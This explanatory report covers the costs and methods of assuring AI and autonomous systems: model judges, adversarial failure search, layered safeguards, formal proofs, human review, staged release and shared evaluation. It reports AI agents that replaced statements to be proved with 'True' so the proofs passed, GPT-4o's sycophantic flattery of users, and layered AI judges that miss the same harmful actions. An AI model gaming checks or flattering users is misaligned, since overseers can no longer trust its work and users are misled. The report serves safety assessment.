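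Better ways of choosing tasks for a small benchmark can reduce the risk of large errors in estimating results on the full one. The method in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) cut this risk by about 68% on six benchmarks, compared with random selection and two earlier methods. But even the full benchmark may have too few tasks to reveal a rare failure.

A small project may not be able to use these methods. Ndzomga's filter needs results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark before it can pick out the useful tasks. A charity with one agent and its own test cases doesn't have those results.

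### Model judges

For many projects, grading costs more than running the tests. A model judge, an AI model that grades another model's output, can do much of the grading for far less than an expert would charge, but it can still be expensive. In PaperBench, a small model cost $66 to grade one paper replication attempt against about 400 criteria. A stronger model would have cost about $830, roughly twice as much as the attempt itself.

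When failures are rare, the rate at which a judge agrees with human experts can be very misleading, though developers often cite it to defend the judge. Suppose 30 of 3,000 runs are harmful. A judge that catches 24 of them, misses six and wrongly flags 60 harmless runs agrees with the experts 97.8% of the time. A judge that approved every run would agree with them 99% of the time but catch none of the harmful runs. A safety team therefore needs to know both the share of harmful runs that the judge catches and the share of harmless runs that it flags.

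Judges also make systematic errors. They tend to prefer longer answers, may change their verdict when two answers swap places, and can favour text written by a similar model. Running each comparison in both orders helps with the position error. Repeating the comparison with the same judge doesn't help much with the other two, because the judge is likely to make the same mistake again.

Ordinary grading programs can be wrong too. Ndzomga cites research on ten widely used agent benchmarks, seven of which had tasks that a trivial agent could pass or graders that gave credit for incorrect results.

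#### Correcting the judge with a few human grades

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap grades with a few reliable ones. Experts grade a random sample of the runs, and the difference between their grades and the judge's shows how far off the judge is on average. Counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0:

failure rate ≈ judge's average over all runs + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade) over the sample

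Suppose a judge grades 10,000 runs and marks 23% as failures. An expert grades 500 of those runs and finds 100 failures, where the judge had marked 110. The judge therefore overcounts failures by 10 in 500, or two percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 21%. If the two disagreed on 20 runs in all, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points. The margin would be about 3.5 points using the expert's 500 grades alone.

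Reaching 1.9 points without the judge would take about 1,700 expert grades. At the earlier prices of $1.84 a run and $30 a grade, that would cost about $54,000. The combined method costs about $33,000 plus the judge's fees. The saving is proportionally smaller than the drop in expert grades because the combined method needs 8,300 more runs.

*Sim2Val* (2025) applies a similar correction to vehicle testing, combining many cheap tests, such as simulations, with fewer real ones. It assumes that both kinds of test are drawn from the conditions in which the car will be used, but engineers often collect extra data on dangerous situations. It also estimates only averages.

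Most of the benefit is lost when failures are rare. Suppose a team wants to show that its agent fails at most once in 1,000 runs, and the judge finds no failures in 3,000. This result supports the claim only if the judge would have noticed any failures. If it misses one failure in every 1,000 runs, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none of the missed failures, so the expert's correction would probably be zero. Ruling out that many missed failures by random sampling would take about 3,000 expert grades, as many as the full test.

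It may be better to test the judge on known failures. If it catches all 300 failures in a varied set, the team can claim with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1% of failures like these. Having an expert check the 300 examples costs $9,000. If the judge then flags 60 of the 3,000 real runs, reviewing them costs another $1,800. If every flag is false, the team can support its claim with about $10,800 of expert time instead of $90,000, although with slightly lower confidence because the claim relies on two uncertain results. The weakness is that the 1% limit applies only to failures like those in the test set. A judge that reliably spots an overdose in a medical answer may still miss a dangerous combination of two drugs.

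### Automated search for failures

A tester who only wants to find faults doesn't need test conditions to occur at realistic frequencies. In adversarial testing, a program searches for conditions in which the system fails and uses the result of each attempt to choose the next.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation a vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the search program added errors to the truck's estimate of where that vehicle was. They compared random errors with two search methods, each of which first trained on 1,000 runs:

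| Method | Test runs | Runs that ended in a crash | Computing cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Each search used only about $20 of computing, including training runs but not preliminary tuning. Adaptive stress testing rewards a program for causing crashes with errors that are as likely as possible. It found crashes quickly but tended to repeat one pattern. The diffusion method keeps the most dangerous 30% of its attempts and learns to generate more like them. It found fewer crashes, but they were more varied and involved more plausible errors. In four of its nine crashes, the truck could not have braked in time. The other five pointed to faults in the planning software.

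In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to predict which untested conditions would be most dangerous. Their program found failures with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a systematic grid of tests, but the driving software handled only a simplified two-lane highway. The researchers could also stop the search once it had found every group of failures, because they already knew from the grid where the failures were. A team testing a new product wouldn't have that information, so it wouldn't know when to stop.

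Language model developers search for failures in a similar way. One model writes requests or sets up situations meant to provoke bad behaviour in another, and a judge grades the response. In an AI-run audit, an agent plans the whole investigation, follows up suspicious answers and reports what it finds. These searches depend on the judge's accuracy and on the tested model behaving as it would in real use, which is doubtful if it recognises the test.

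#### Why finding faults does not measure their rate

The 94.6% in the truck experiment is the success rate of a program trained to make the truck crash, not the truck's own crash rate. The random runs are better evidence of how often the truck would crash. By the rule of three, 2,000 random runs without a crash put the rate below 0.15% of such cut-ins, if real sensor errors resemble the simulated ones.

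Suppose a search finds one fault in each of two trucks. The conditions that trigger the first truck's fault occur once in 100 cut-ins, and those that trigger the second's occur once in 10 million. The search results look the same, but the first truck is 100,000 times more likely to crash because of its fault. Engineers may want to fix both trucks, but only the first has to stay off the road until they do.

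Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) describes three tasks of increasing difficulty: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failures are. Only one of the nine tools that researchers had surveyed estimated probability. Anthony Corso, one of those researchers, said that in a city "you can always find some pathological situation" in which a driverless car will crash. Finding a crash therefore doesn't by itself show that the car is unacceptably dangerous.

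Corso also argued that confidence should grow the longer such a search runs without finding a failure. This is reasonable if the search is good at finding failures, and a team can check that by planting some. Suppose an AI auditor finds 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 real ones. If the real faults were as easy to find as the planted ones, there would be about 40 in total, with ten still undiscovered. But the remaining faults are probably harder to find than the planted ones, so the total may be higher. The calculation also doesn't estimate how often any of them would cause harm.

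Search and importance sampling work well together. A search can reveal dangerous conditions that the tester had not thought of. The tester can then simulate those conditions more often than they occur in practice and reweight the results to correct for this. Searching first reduces the risk of oversampling the wrong conditions, but the tester still needs real data on how often the dangerous ones occur.

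The savings below come from different experiments and are not directly comparable.

| Method | Saving | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated simulation | About 2,100 times fewer tests in the 2023 highway simulation | The failure rate under the simulated conditions | Unrealistic simulation, or failures where the tester rarely looked |
| Smaller benchmarks | 100–200 times for static tests, 2–3.5 times for agents | Which system scores higher | The ranking sets no limit on rare failures |
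| Model judge alone | Most of the expert's time | Which runs a person should check | Systematic errors and missed failures |
| Judge corrected by experts | Over a third of the cost in the example above, before the judge's fees | The average rate of fairly common failures | Little saving when failures are rare |
| Automated search | Crashes within 300 test runs, after training, where 2,000 random runs found none | That a particular fault exists | No failure rate, and weak evidence when it finds nothing |

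## Can safeguards and gradual release replace testing before release?

When failures must be very rare, even the cheaper tests can be expensive. Developers can sometimes reduce this expense by changing the product instead of the tests. If each failure does less damage or reaches fewer people, a higher failure rate is acceptable under the cost formula given earlier, so the developer doesn't have to prove that failures are as rare.

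A separate check on the model's actions can have the same effect. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in at most one run in 100, and the check misses at most one harmful attempt in 100. Harm then occurs in at most one run in 10,000. Showing this by testing the whole system takes 30,000 runs without harm. Testing the agent and the check separately takes only 300 runs in which the agent attempts nothing harmful and 300 harmful attempts that the check stops. Each result has 95% confidence, so confidence in the combined claim is somewhat lower. This works only if the 300 test attempts resemble the ones the agent would make.

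### Runtime safeguards

A runtime safeguard checks or limits a system's actions while it operates. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A much simpler controller can stop the machine or keep it stable. A safety monitor switches to the simple controller when the complex one brings the machine too close to danger.

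Nesti and colleagues built two examples. One balanced a pole on a rotating arm, and they could calculate the states from which the simple controller could still recover. The other was a small rover, which was too complicated for that calculation, so they used limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. The backup prevented failures in both. They also isolated the safety software from the neural network so that a cyberattack on one would not disable the other. However, switching back and forth can make a machine unstable, and a slow switch may come too late.

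*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that safeguards are meant to limit what a learned controller can do, so that the developer doesn't have to verify the controller itself. If this works, the developer can replace the model without repeating the whole safety argument, which would save much of the work of updates. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a common way of certifying these systems removes this advantage. A developer can easily lose it by measuring how well a check catches one model's mistakes and then installing a model that makes different ones. A fixed speed limit is more robust because it applies whatever the model does.

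The backup also needs something safe to do. A rover can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a robotaxi that stops may block a fire engine. The monitor needs reliable information too, because a rule about keeping away from obstacles won't help if the sensors miss one.

### When a second layer adds little

Developers often put several checks in front of an AI agent and multiply the checks' miss rates to estimate how often a harmful action will get past all of them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this estimate on 560 harmful actions, such as deleting a production database. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that searched each action's text for dangerous patterns, and the others were models that judged the action.

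The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of harmful actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would together have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Adding the second judge only halved the misses, while a judge with independent errors would have cut them by about 90%.

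Some actions are hard for any judge to recognise, much as separate programming teams tend to get the same difficult inputs wrong. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), shared difficulty alone was enough to predict that language models would fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Using different models helps, but it doesn't make the hard cases easier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so a team that chooses the two best judges may find that both miss many of the same actions.

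Correlation matters most when failures are rare. If each layer misses a share p of harmful actions and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in different models' answers. With that value, the formula gives:

| Each layer misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with a correlation of 0.25 |
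|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 31 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 4,000 |

The correlation may differ for very rare errors, but a team that assumes it is zero could be wrong by a factor of 250.

A safeguard layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Yang found that extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught no harmful actions that three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, yet it caught two or three that the judges had missed.

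Yang's results don't cover an attacker who studies the rules and writes around them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a set of cases from areas the rules weren't written for. Extra layers also raise more false alarms. If each of two layers wrongly stops 3% of harmless actions, together they may stop up to 6%, and users who keep getting false alarms have a reason to turn the safeguard off.

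### Proving that a safeguard works

A formal proof covers every case described in a safeguard's specification, while tests check only a sample. The developer states precisely what the code must do and proves that it does, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step.

Proving software correct used to be extremely expensive. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can access). Klein and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the kernel took 2.2 person-years to develop and 20.5 to prove correct, including nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The total came to $362 per line of code. They estimated that proving a similar new kernel would take about six person-years.

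AI has since greatly reduced the work such proofs require. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. Their AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or their own time. Even if both researchers worked every day, they spent a little over half a person-year, about a tenth of what Klein and colleagues expected for a second kernel. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different properties. The work uncovered 13 bugs, 10 of them in the kernel.

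Agents also made updates faster to verify. After a change to the kernel, repairing the proofs took a median of 35 minutes of agent time, though the worst case took 12 hours. On seL4, one person needed two or three days to verify small optimisations that took a day to write.

Another group used AI agents to move CompCert, a verified C compiler, from one proof system to another in about six weeks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CompCert4Lean* that one expert directed the agents, giving technical guidance in only three of 1,071 messages. The first version had taken about three person-years, but the agents had its finished proofs to follow. Wang and colleagues also report that OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, many with computer-checkable proofs, including one of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

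#### What a proof leaves out

AI has made proofs easier to produce but not, by itself, easier to trust, as *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out. A proof covers only what is in its specification, so someone has to check that the specification means what they want. In the compiler project, the first audit found that agents had replaced 1,091 of the statements they were supposed to prove with the single word "True". The code had built without errors, and a proof checker would have accepted a proof of each of these statements.

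Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a similar problem. Late in the project, they learned that their theorem about surviving a crash was empty, because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk each time. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. They fixed the problem, but the final theorem still has limits. It restricts what the system may print without requiring it to print anything, so a kernel that froze would satisfy it. It also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another, and it depends on a hardware model in which the researchers found mistakes.

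For AI products, a proof is most useful for the safeguard, because a rule such as "this program cannot change these files" is precise enough to prove. The xv6 proof includes a sandbox, a restricted space for running untrusted programs, and shows that a program inside it cannot alter any file except those it was given. The limit would hold for an AI agent however badly it behaved. But a sandboxed program can still print anything on the screen, including a fake system prompt. So a proved sandbox could stop an agent from deleting a patient's records but not from recommending the wrong dose.

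### Passing difficult cases to people

A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer and passing the case to a person. The simplest method is to refer every case in which the model's confidence falls below a set threshold.

Suppose a hypothetical agent handles 10,000 requests a year and gets 200 wrong. If the 1,000 cases it is least confident about contain 150 of the errors, people can review those cases at $30 each for $30,000, or $200 per error. The next 1,000 cases might contain only 20 errors, which raises the cost to $1,500 per error. The last 30 errors are among the answers the agent was most confident about, so to find them all the team would have to pay for people to check nearly everything. Unlike the cost of a test, the cost of review recurs every year and grows with use.

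The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every error they see, but experiments suggest they often don't. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The researchers first showed ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the percentages may not apply in a real clinic.

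Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a real system in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI answer with citations and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

Worryingly, physicians who had been right were more likely to switch to the AI's wrong answer if they thought a citation supported it. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no citation supported the AI. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference. The physicians had to write down their own answer before they saw the AI's, which is a common recommendation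 for preventing this problem, but it wasn't enough.

Overall, physicians in that position gave up a right answer about a third of the time. If reviewers in the earlier example also accepted a third of the wrong answers they saw, 100 errors would remain instead of 50. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce this bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is when a second opinion would be most valuable.

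A better model can even make the combination less safe. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 blog post, suggests that some self-driving cars may be good enough to make the safety driver complacent but not good enough to drive alone. For example, if a car needs help every 10 miles and the driver misses one in 10,000 of those moments, a dangerous error goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. If the improved car needs help every 1,000 miles but the driver now misses one moment in 50, a dangerous error goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles.

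A team can measure this by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. The chapter *Safety* suggests inserting wrong predictions into a working product, so that its designers have to make it safe when the model is wrong. The planted errors must not reach a customer.

### Making each failure smaller

Limiting what a system may do is often the cheapest safeguard. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund requests a year, and its owner will accept $5,000 in mistaken refunds. If a mistake can cost $5,000, the agent may make only one mistake in 10,000 requests, and showing this takes 30,000 tests. If the software caps each refund at $50, the agent may make one mistake in 100 requests, and 300 tests are enough. At the earlier price of $31.84 to run and grade each test, the cap cuts the cost of testing from about $955,000 to under $10,000.

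A cap on each refund doesn't help much if the agent issues thousands of them overnight, so the owner should also cap the daily total. With a limit of $1,000 a day, an agent that malfunctions throughout a three-day weekend loses at most $3,000. The owner can rely on this limit without knowing anything about the model, if the few lines of code that enforce it are correct and the agent has no other way to send money. Likewise, forbidding an agent to delete files is pointless if it can still run any command.

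Making actions reversible also lowers the loss, but only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose a wrongly deleted record costs $10 to restore from a 30-day archive and $10,000 if it is lost permanently. If staff notice 99% of wrong deletions within 30 days, the average loss is about $110. If they notice 90%, it is about $1,010. Some actions, such as sending a private file to a stranger, cannot be undone.

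Limits delay some customers, since anyone owed $80 must now wait for a person. The owner will be tempted to raise the cap after a few good months, but those months are evidence about an agent that could lose only $50 at a time, and they may not include enough large requests to show how it handles them. Limiting the operational domain involves the same trade-off.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release starts with little or no exposure and increases it as results come in. The first stage can be shadow mode, in which the new system receives real cases but nobody acts on its output. A hospital could record how a triage model would have ranked each patient and compare this with what the nurse decided. This costs little and puts no patient at risk, but it can't show how nurses would behave if they saw the ranking.

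Shadow mode works less well when the system's actions change what happens next. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* explains that engineers can feed recordings of human driving to a car's software and see where it would have decided differently. But if the software would have turned left where the human went straight, the recording doesn't show what the car would have encountered after that point.

Next, the developer releases the system to a small group of users and then to larger ones, as Waymo did by opening one area at a time. Automatic rollback restores the old version if a measure such as the number of complaints crosses a limit.

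#### How many people meet a rare failure?

Suppose a product has a million uses a day, each by a different person, and a new version fails once in 10,000 uses. The team recognises the problem after noticing three failures, then needs some time to restore the old version. The table shows the average number of people who experience the failure.

| Share of failures noticed | Time to roll back | Released to everyone | Released to 1% first |
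|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 day | 160 | 61 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 day | 106 | 7 |
| 1 in 2 | 15 minutes | 7 | 6 |

In the first row, about 60 people have to experience the failure before the team notices three cases, however small the first group is. A small group only reduces the number who experience it while the team is rolling back. It also delays detection, since 60 failures take about two months to occur at 1% of normal use. If the team expanded the release after a week, about seven failures would have occurred, and the team would almost certainly have noticed fewer than three.

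Good monitoring and fast rollback therefore matter as much as a small first group. But every version of the scheme harms at least six people, because the team learns about the failure from the people it harms. That much harm may be acceptable if the error is a wrong refund, but not if it is a fatal dose.

#### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that scale, a failure that affects one user in 10,000 each week would affect 50,000 people.

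The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. It began restoring the old version on Monday and took about 24 hours to do so, to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users' reactions were positive.

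The trial with a small group failed because it measured approval, and people tend to approve of flattery. OpenAI thinks the update's training may also have contributed to the problem by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal. An automatic rollback based on those ratings would probably have kept the new version. OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before releases, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good, and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers. Rolling back the model could protect future users but not undo decisions people had already made on its advice.

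### Are users being experimented on?

Staged release uses the public to find out whether a product is safe, often without telling them. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* discusses this objection to testing self-driving cars on public roads. It accepts that testing puts people at risk, but replies that society already lets teenagers learn to drive in traffic, and that lessons from one robotaxi improve the whole fleet. It argues that a test is acceptable if the car and its safety driver together are about as safe as an ordinary driver, since people already accept that level of risk for pizza delivery.

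That is a reasonable standard, but a company cannot measure its cars' death rate before it starts. It has to rely on evidence about less serious errors and how often its safety drivers miss them. The comparison with teenagers also leaves out that a company profits from its experiment and can pay for safer alternatives, as the post acknowledges.

For some products, consent helps justify a gradual release. OpenAI can tell its volunteers that they are trying something unfinished, and people who decline can keep the old version. But a pedestrian can't decline to share the road with a test car, and a patient may not know that a hospital is using a new triage model. When people can't refuse, the developer needs stronger evidence before the first stage, and someone outside the product team should be able to stop the trial.

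Releasing to everyone at once exposes more people to the same uncertainty, so it doesn't avoid the ethical problem. For a product whose likely failures are small and reversible, starting with a few informed users is usually the fairest way to learn what else can go wrong.

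## Can projects share the cost of assurance?

Thousands of products run on the same few AI models, and their developers often pay separately for nearly the same tests. Sharing evidence should lower their costs, because evidence is expensive to produce but almost free to copy. In the earlier triage example, 100 hospitals that shared one $600,000 test would pay $6,000 each.

Sharing the cost is difficult because each organisation has a reason to let others pay first. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluation infrastructure a public good, because everyone needs it but no single organisation has enough reason to build it. If 100 hospitals need the same evidence, one that waits until the other 99 have paid may get it for nothing. The Hugging Face article on evaluation costs describes a lab, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay for overlapping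 runs of the same benchmarks and rarely keep the detailed outputs where the next team could use them.

### Why evidence about a model doesn't carry over to a product

Even free evidence about a model doesn't automatically apply to a product built on it. The product's developer gives the model instructions, connects it to documents and tools, and offers it to particular users. Each step can create failures that the model's tests didn't cover. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit backed by Singapore's government, calls work on model safety necessary but not sufficient. For example, a standard measure of summary quality might weigh every fact equally, but a colonoscopy summary that gets the number of polyps wrong may be useless however good the rest is.

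Carmakers have the same problem with parts, because a supplier often designs a chip or sensor before it knows which cars will use it. ISO 26262, the car safety standard, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car and bases its safety work on them, and the carmaker must check those assumptions against the real vehicle. Suppose the supplier of a steering controller assumes that a separate circuit will detect a freeze within 10 milliseconds. If the carmaker's circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the supplier's evidence doesn't cover that car until someone changes the design or shows that the longer delay is safe.

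An AI developer could publish similar assumptions: the users are adults writing in English, a content filter is on, and the model can't take actions by itself. The developer of a Spanish-language pharmacy chatbot that can change customers' orders would then see that two of the assumptions are false and know which tests to repeat. The method is weaker for AI, though, because nobody can list everything that might affect a language model's answer.

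A local test can reliably detect only a severe mismatch between a hospital's cases and those in the shared test. Suppose the shared evidence shows that the triage model makes harmful errors in at most one case in 10,000, and each hospital tests 300 of its own cases for another $6,000. If the model's error rate at one hospital is one in 100, perhaps because nurses there record symptoms differently, the local test has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the rate is one in 1,000, still ten times the limit, the chance is only 26%. Each hospital pays $12,000 instead of $600,000, but has to justify its belief that its patients resemble those in the shared test.

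### Published test results

Evaluation results that someone has already paid for are the cheapest evidence to share. Every Eval Ever is a common file format and public database for such results. By May 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 different formats.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating roughly 230,000 evaluations would cost $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one. That is about $1 to $1.60 per evaluation, because they assumed short text tests and left out agents, repeated runs and human grading. Reusing one of these results would save very little, so the savings would come mostly from expensive agent tests, such as the $9,500 PaperBench evaluation. Hugging Face's article argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shrinking benchmarks combined, but gives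 no calculation.

Missing details make many results hard to reuse. The model LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the testers used different software. More than 98% of the database's entries don't identify the service that ran the model, even though the same model can behave differently on different services.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 public results, drawn largely from the same database. It found that 96.5% of the measurements lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

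For a small team, the database is also more useful for choosing a capable model than for finding out how often that model does harm. None of its 25 most frequently run benchmarks is devoted to safety.

### Shared safety benchmarks

AILuminate is a shared safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which sends a chatbot single messages meant to provoke bad answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A group of AI models judges the answers. MLCommons keeps the official test messages and the details of the judges secret so that developers can't tune their products to pass.

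Only the top grade has a fixed limit. The others compare the chatbot with a reference, which is the worse of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference gave unacceptable answers to 2% of the messages (an invented figure), the grades would mean:

| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers, if the reference gives 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
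| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more |

"Good" therefore means about as safe as a good small public model, which may not be safe enough for a particular use. The judges also make mistakes, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error can span several grades. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against messages designed to get around its safeguards.

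A company with a public chatbot can use AILuminate to check for offensive or dangerous content without writing thousands of test messages. The benchmark is much less useful to the charity that advises patients on medicines, because it doesn't test whether medical advice is accurate. The first version covered only US English, though MLCommons has since added French. It also tested only single messages, so it could miss harm that develops over a long conversation. There is little public evidence on whether products with better grades harm fewer people.

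More shared tests are coming. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a testing service for developers and a risk label for buyers, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The US standards institute NIST launched voluntary testing on hidden data in July, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first three tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so most developers will have to wait for a task relevant to their product.

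### Public evaluators

Governments can pay for tests and publish the results. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models in areas critical to national security and public safety since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute can afford studies that few companies would fund, such as one on AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

Taxpayers fund the institute's work, and product teams can read the published findings for free. But the institute focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities could help a company decide how tightly to restrict an agent built on that model, but it doesn't measure how often the agent will refund the wrong customer.

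Public bodies also have to decide how much to spend on each test. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests may understate cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes found that small differences in method could have a large effect on the results when public institutes from several countries ran a joint test. One country's finding may therefore not hold under another's procedure, let alone in a product.

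### Singapore's trial of product testing

Singapore tried sharing knowledge of how to test AI products. Its 2025 pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The products included an airport chatbot, a tool for screening job candidates and a hospital system that summarised medical reports.

Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, although a few took hundreds of hours. At the $90 an hour assumed earlier for an expert, 50 to 100 hours would cost $4,500 to $9,000. Most testers used only a few hundred cases. Even with no failures, that many cases can show only that the failure rate is probably below about one in 100. That might be enough for an internal search tool but not for a system that recommends treatment.

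Thirteen of the 17 teams struggled to find or create suitable test data. They rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check public-facing products for harmful content. This is fairly strong evidence that model tests don't replace product tests, because these teams had specialist help and still had to build most of their tests for the particular use.

The hospital's testers compared the final recommendations with an expert's, checked whether the system had extracted the right facts from the medical reports, and ran those facts through the decision rules in the official guideline. If a recommendation was wrong, they could tell which step had failed. Another hospital could copy this method even if it couldn't reuse the results.

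The pilot's organisers did not ask to see the test results, so their report can't show how many products failed, what the teams fixed or whether testing made the products safer. Some testing firms were reluctant to reveal the methods they sell. Participants asked for common standards and a way to accredit testers. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes one result of the pilot, a draft testing guide that covers false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack.

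Shared guidance can help even without new tests. DTA's *Findings and recommendations* reports that in an Australian government trial of a draft AI impact assessment, close to two-thirds of survey respondents said the assessment had helped them identify risks that existing processes would have missed. Respondents may have overstated this, and identifying a risk is only the first step, but other projects can copy a questionnaire at almost no cost.

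### Audits and certificates

An outside audit can save customers from each checking the same product. If 200 customers would each spend $2,000 on their own review, one $30,000 audit that they all trusted would save $370,000. But the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a client by being strict.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters a great deal. Factories there normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment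 alone mattered. AI audits may be even easier to distort, because many judgements about AI are more open to argument than a smoke reading.

Certification can also be honest but assess the wrong thing. ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, sets requirements for a company's procedures but, as MLCommons points out, doesn't specify the measurements that would show whether a model's risk is acceptable. As with DO-178C, a company can comply without anyone knowing how often its product fails.

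Medicine had a serious case of this when the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland argued that its job was to check the company's procedures and documents, not the implants. Procedures still matter, since a company that keeps no record of complaints is unlikely to notice a pattern in them. But a buyer who needs to know the failure rate should ask how many cases the testers ran, how they chose them and how many failed.

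### Incident databases

Teams can also share their failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, holds more than 1,000 incidents, mostly from news reports. Developers can search it for free and turn relevant cases into tests. For example, Air Canada had to compensate a passenger in 2024 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. Any company with a support chatbot could test in an afternoon whether the chatbot makes up refund rules.

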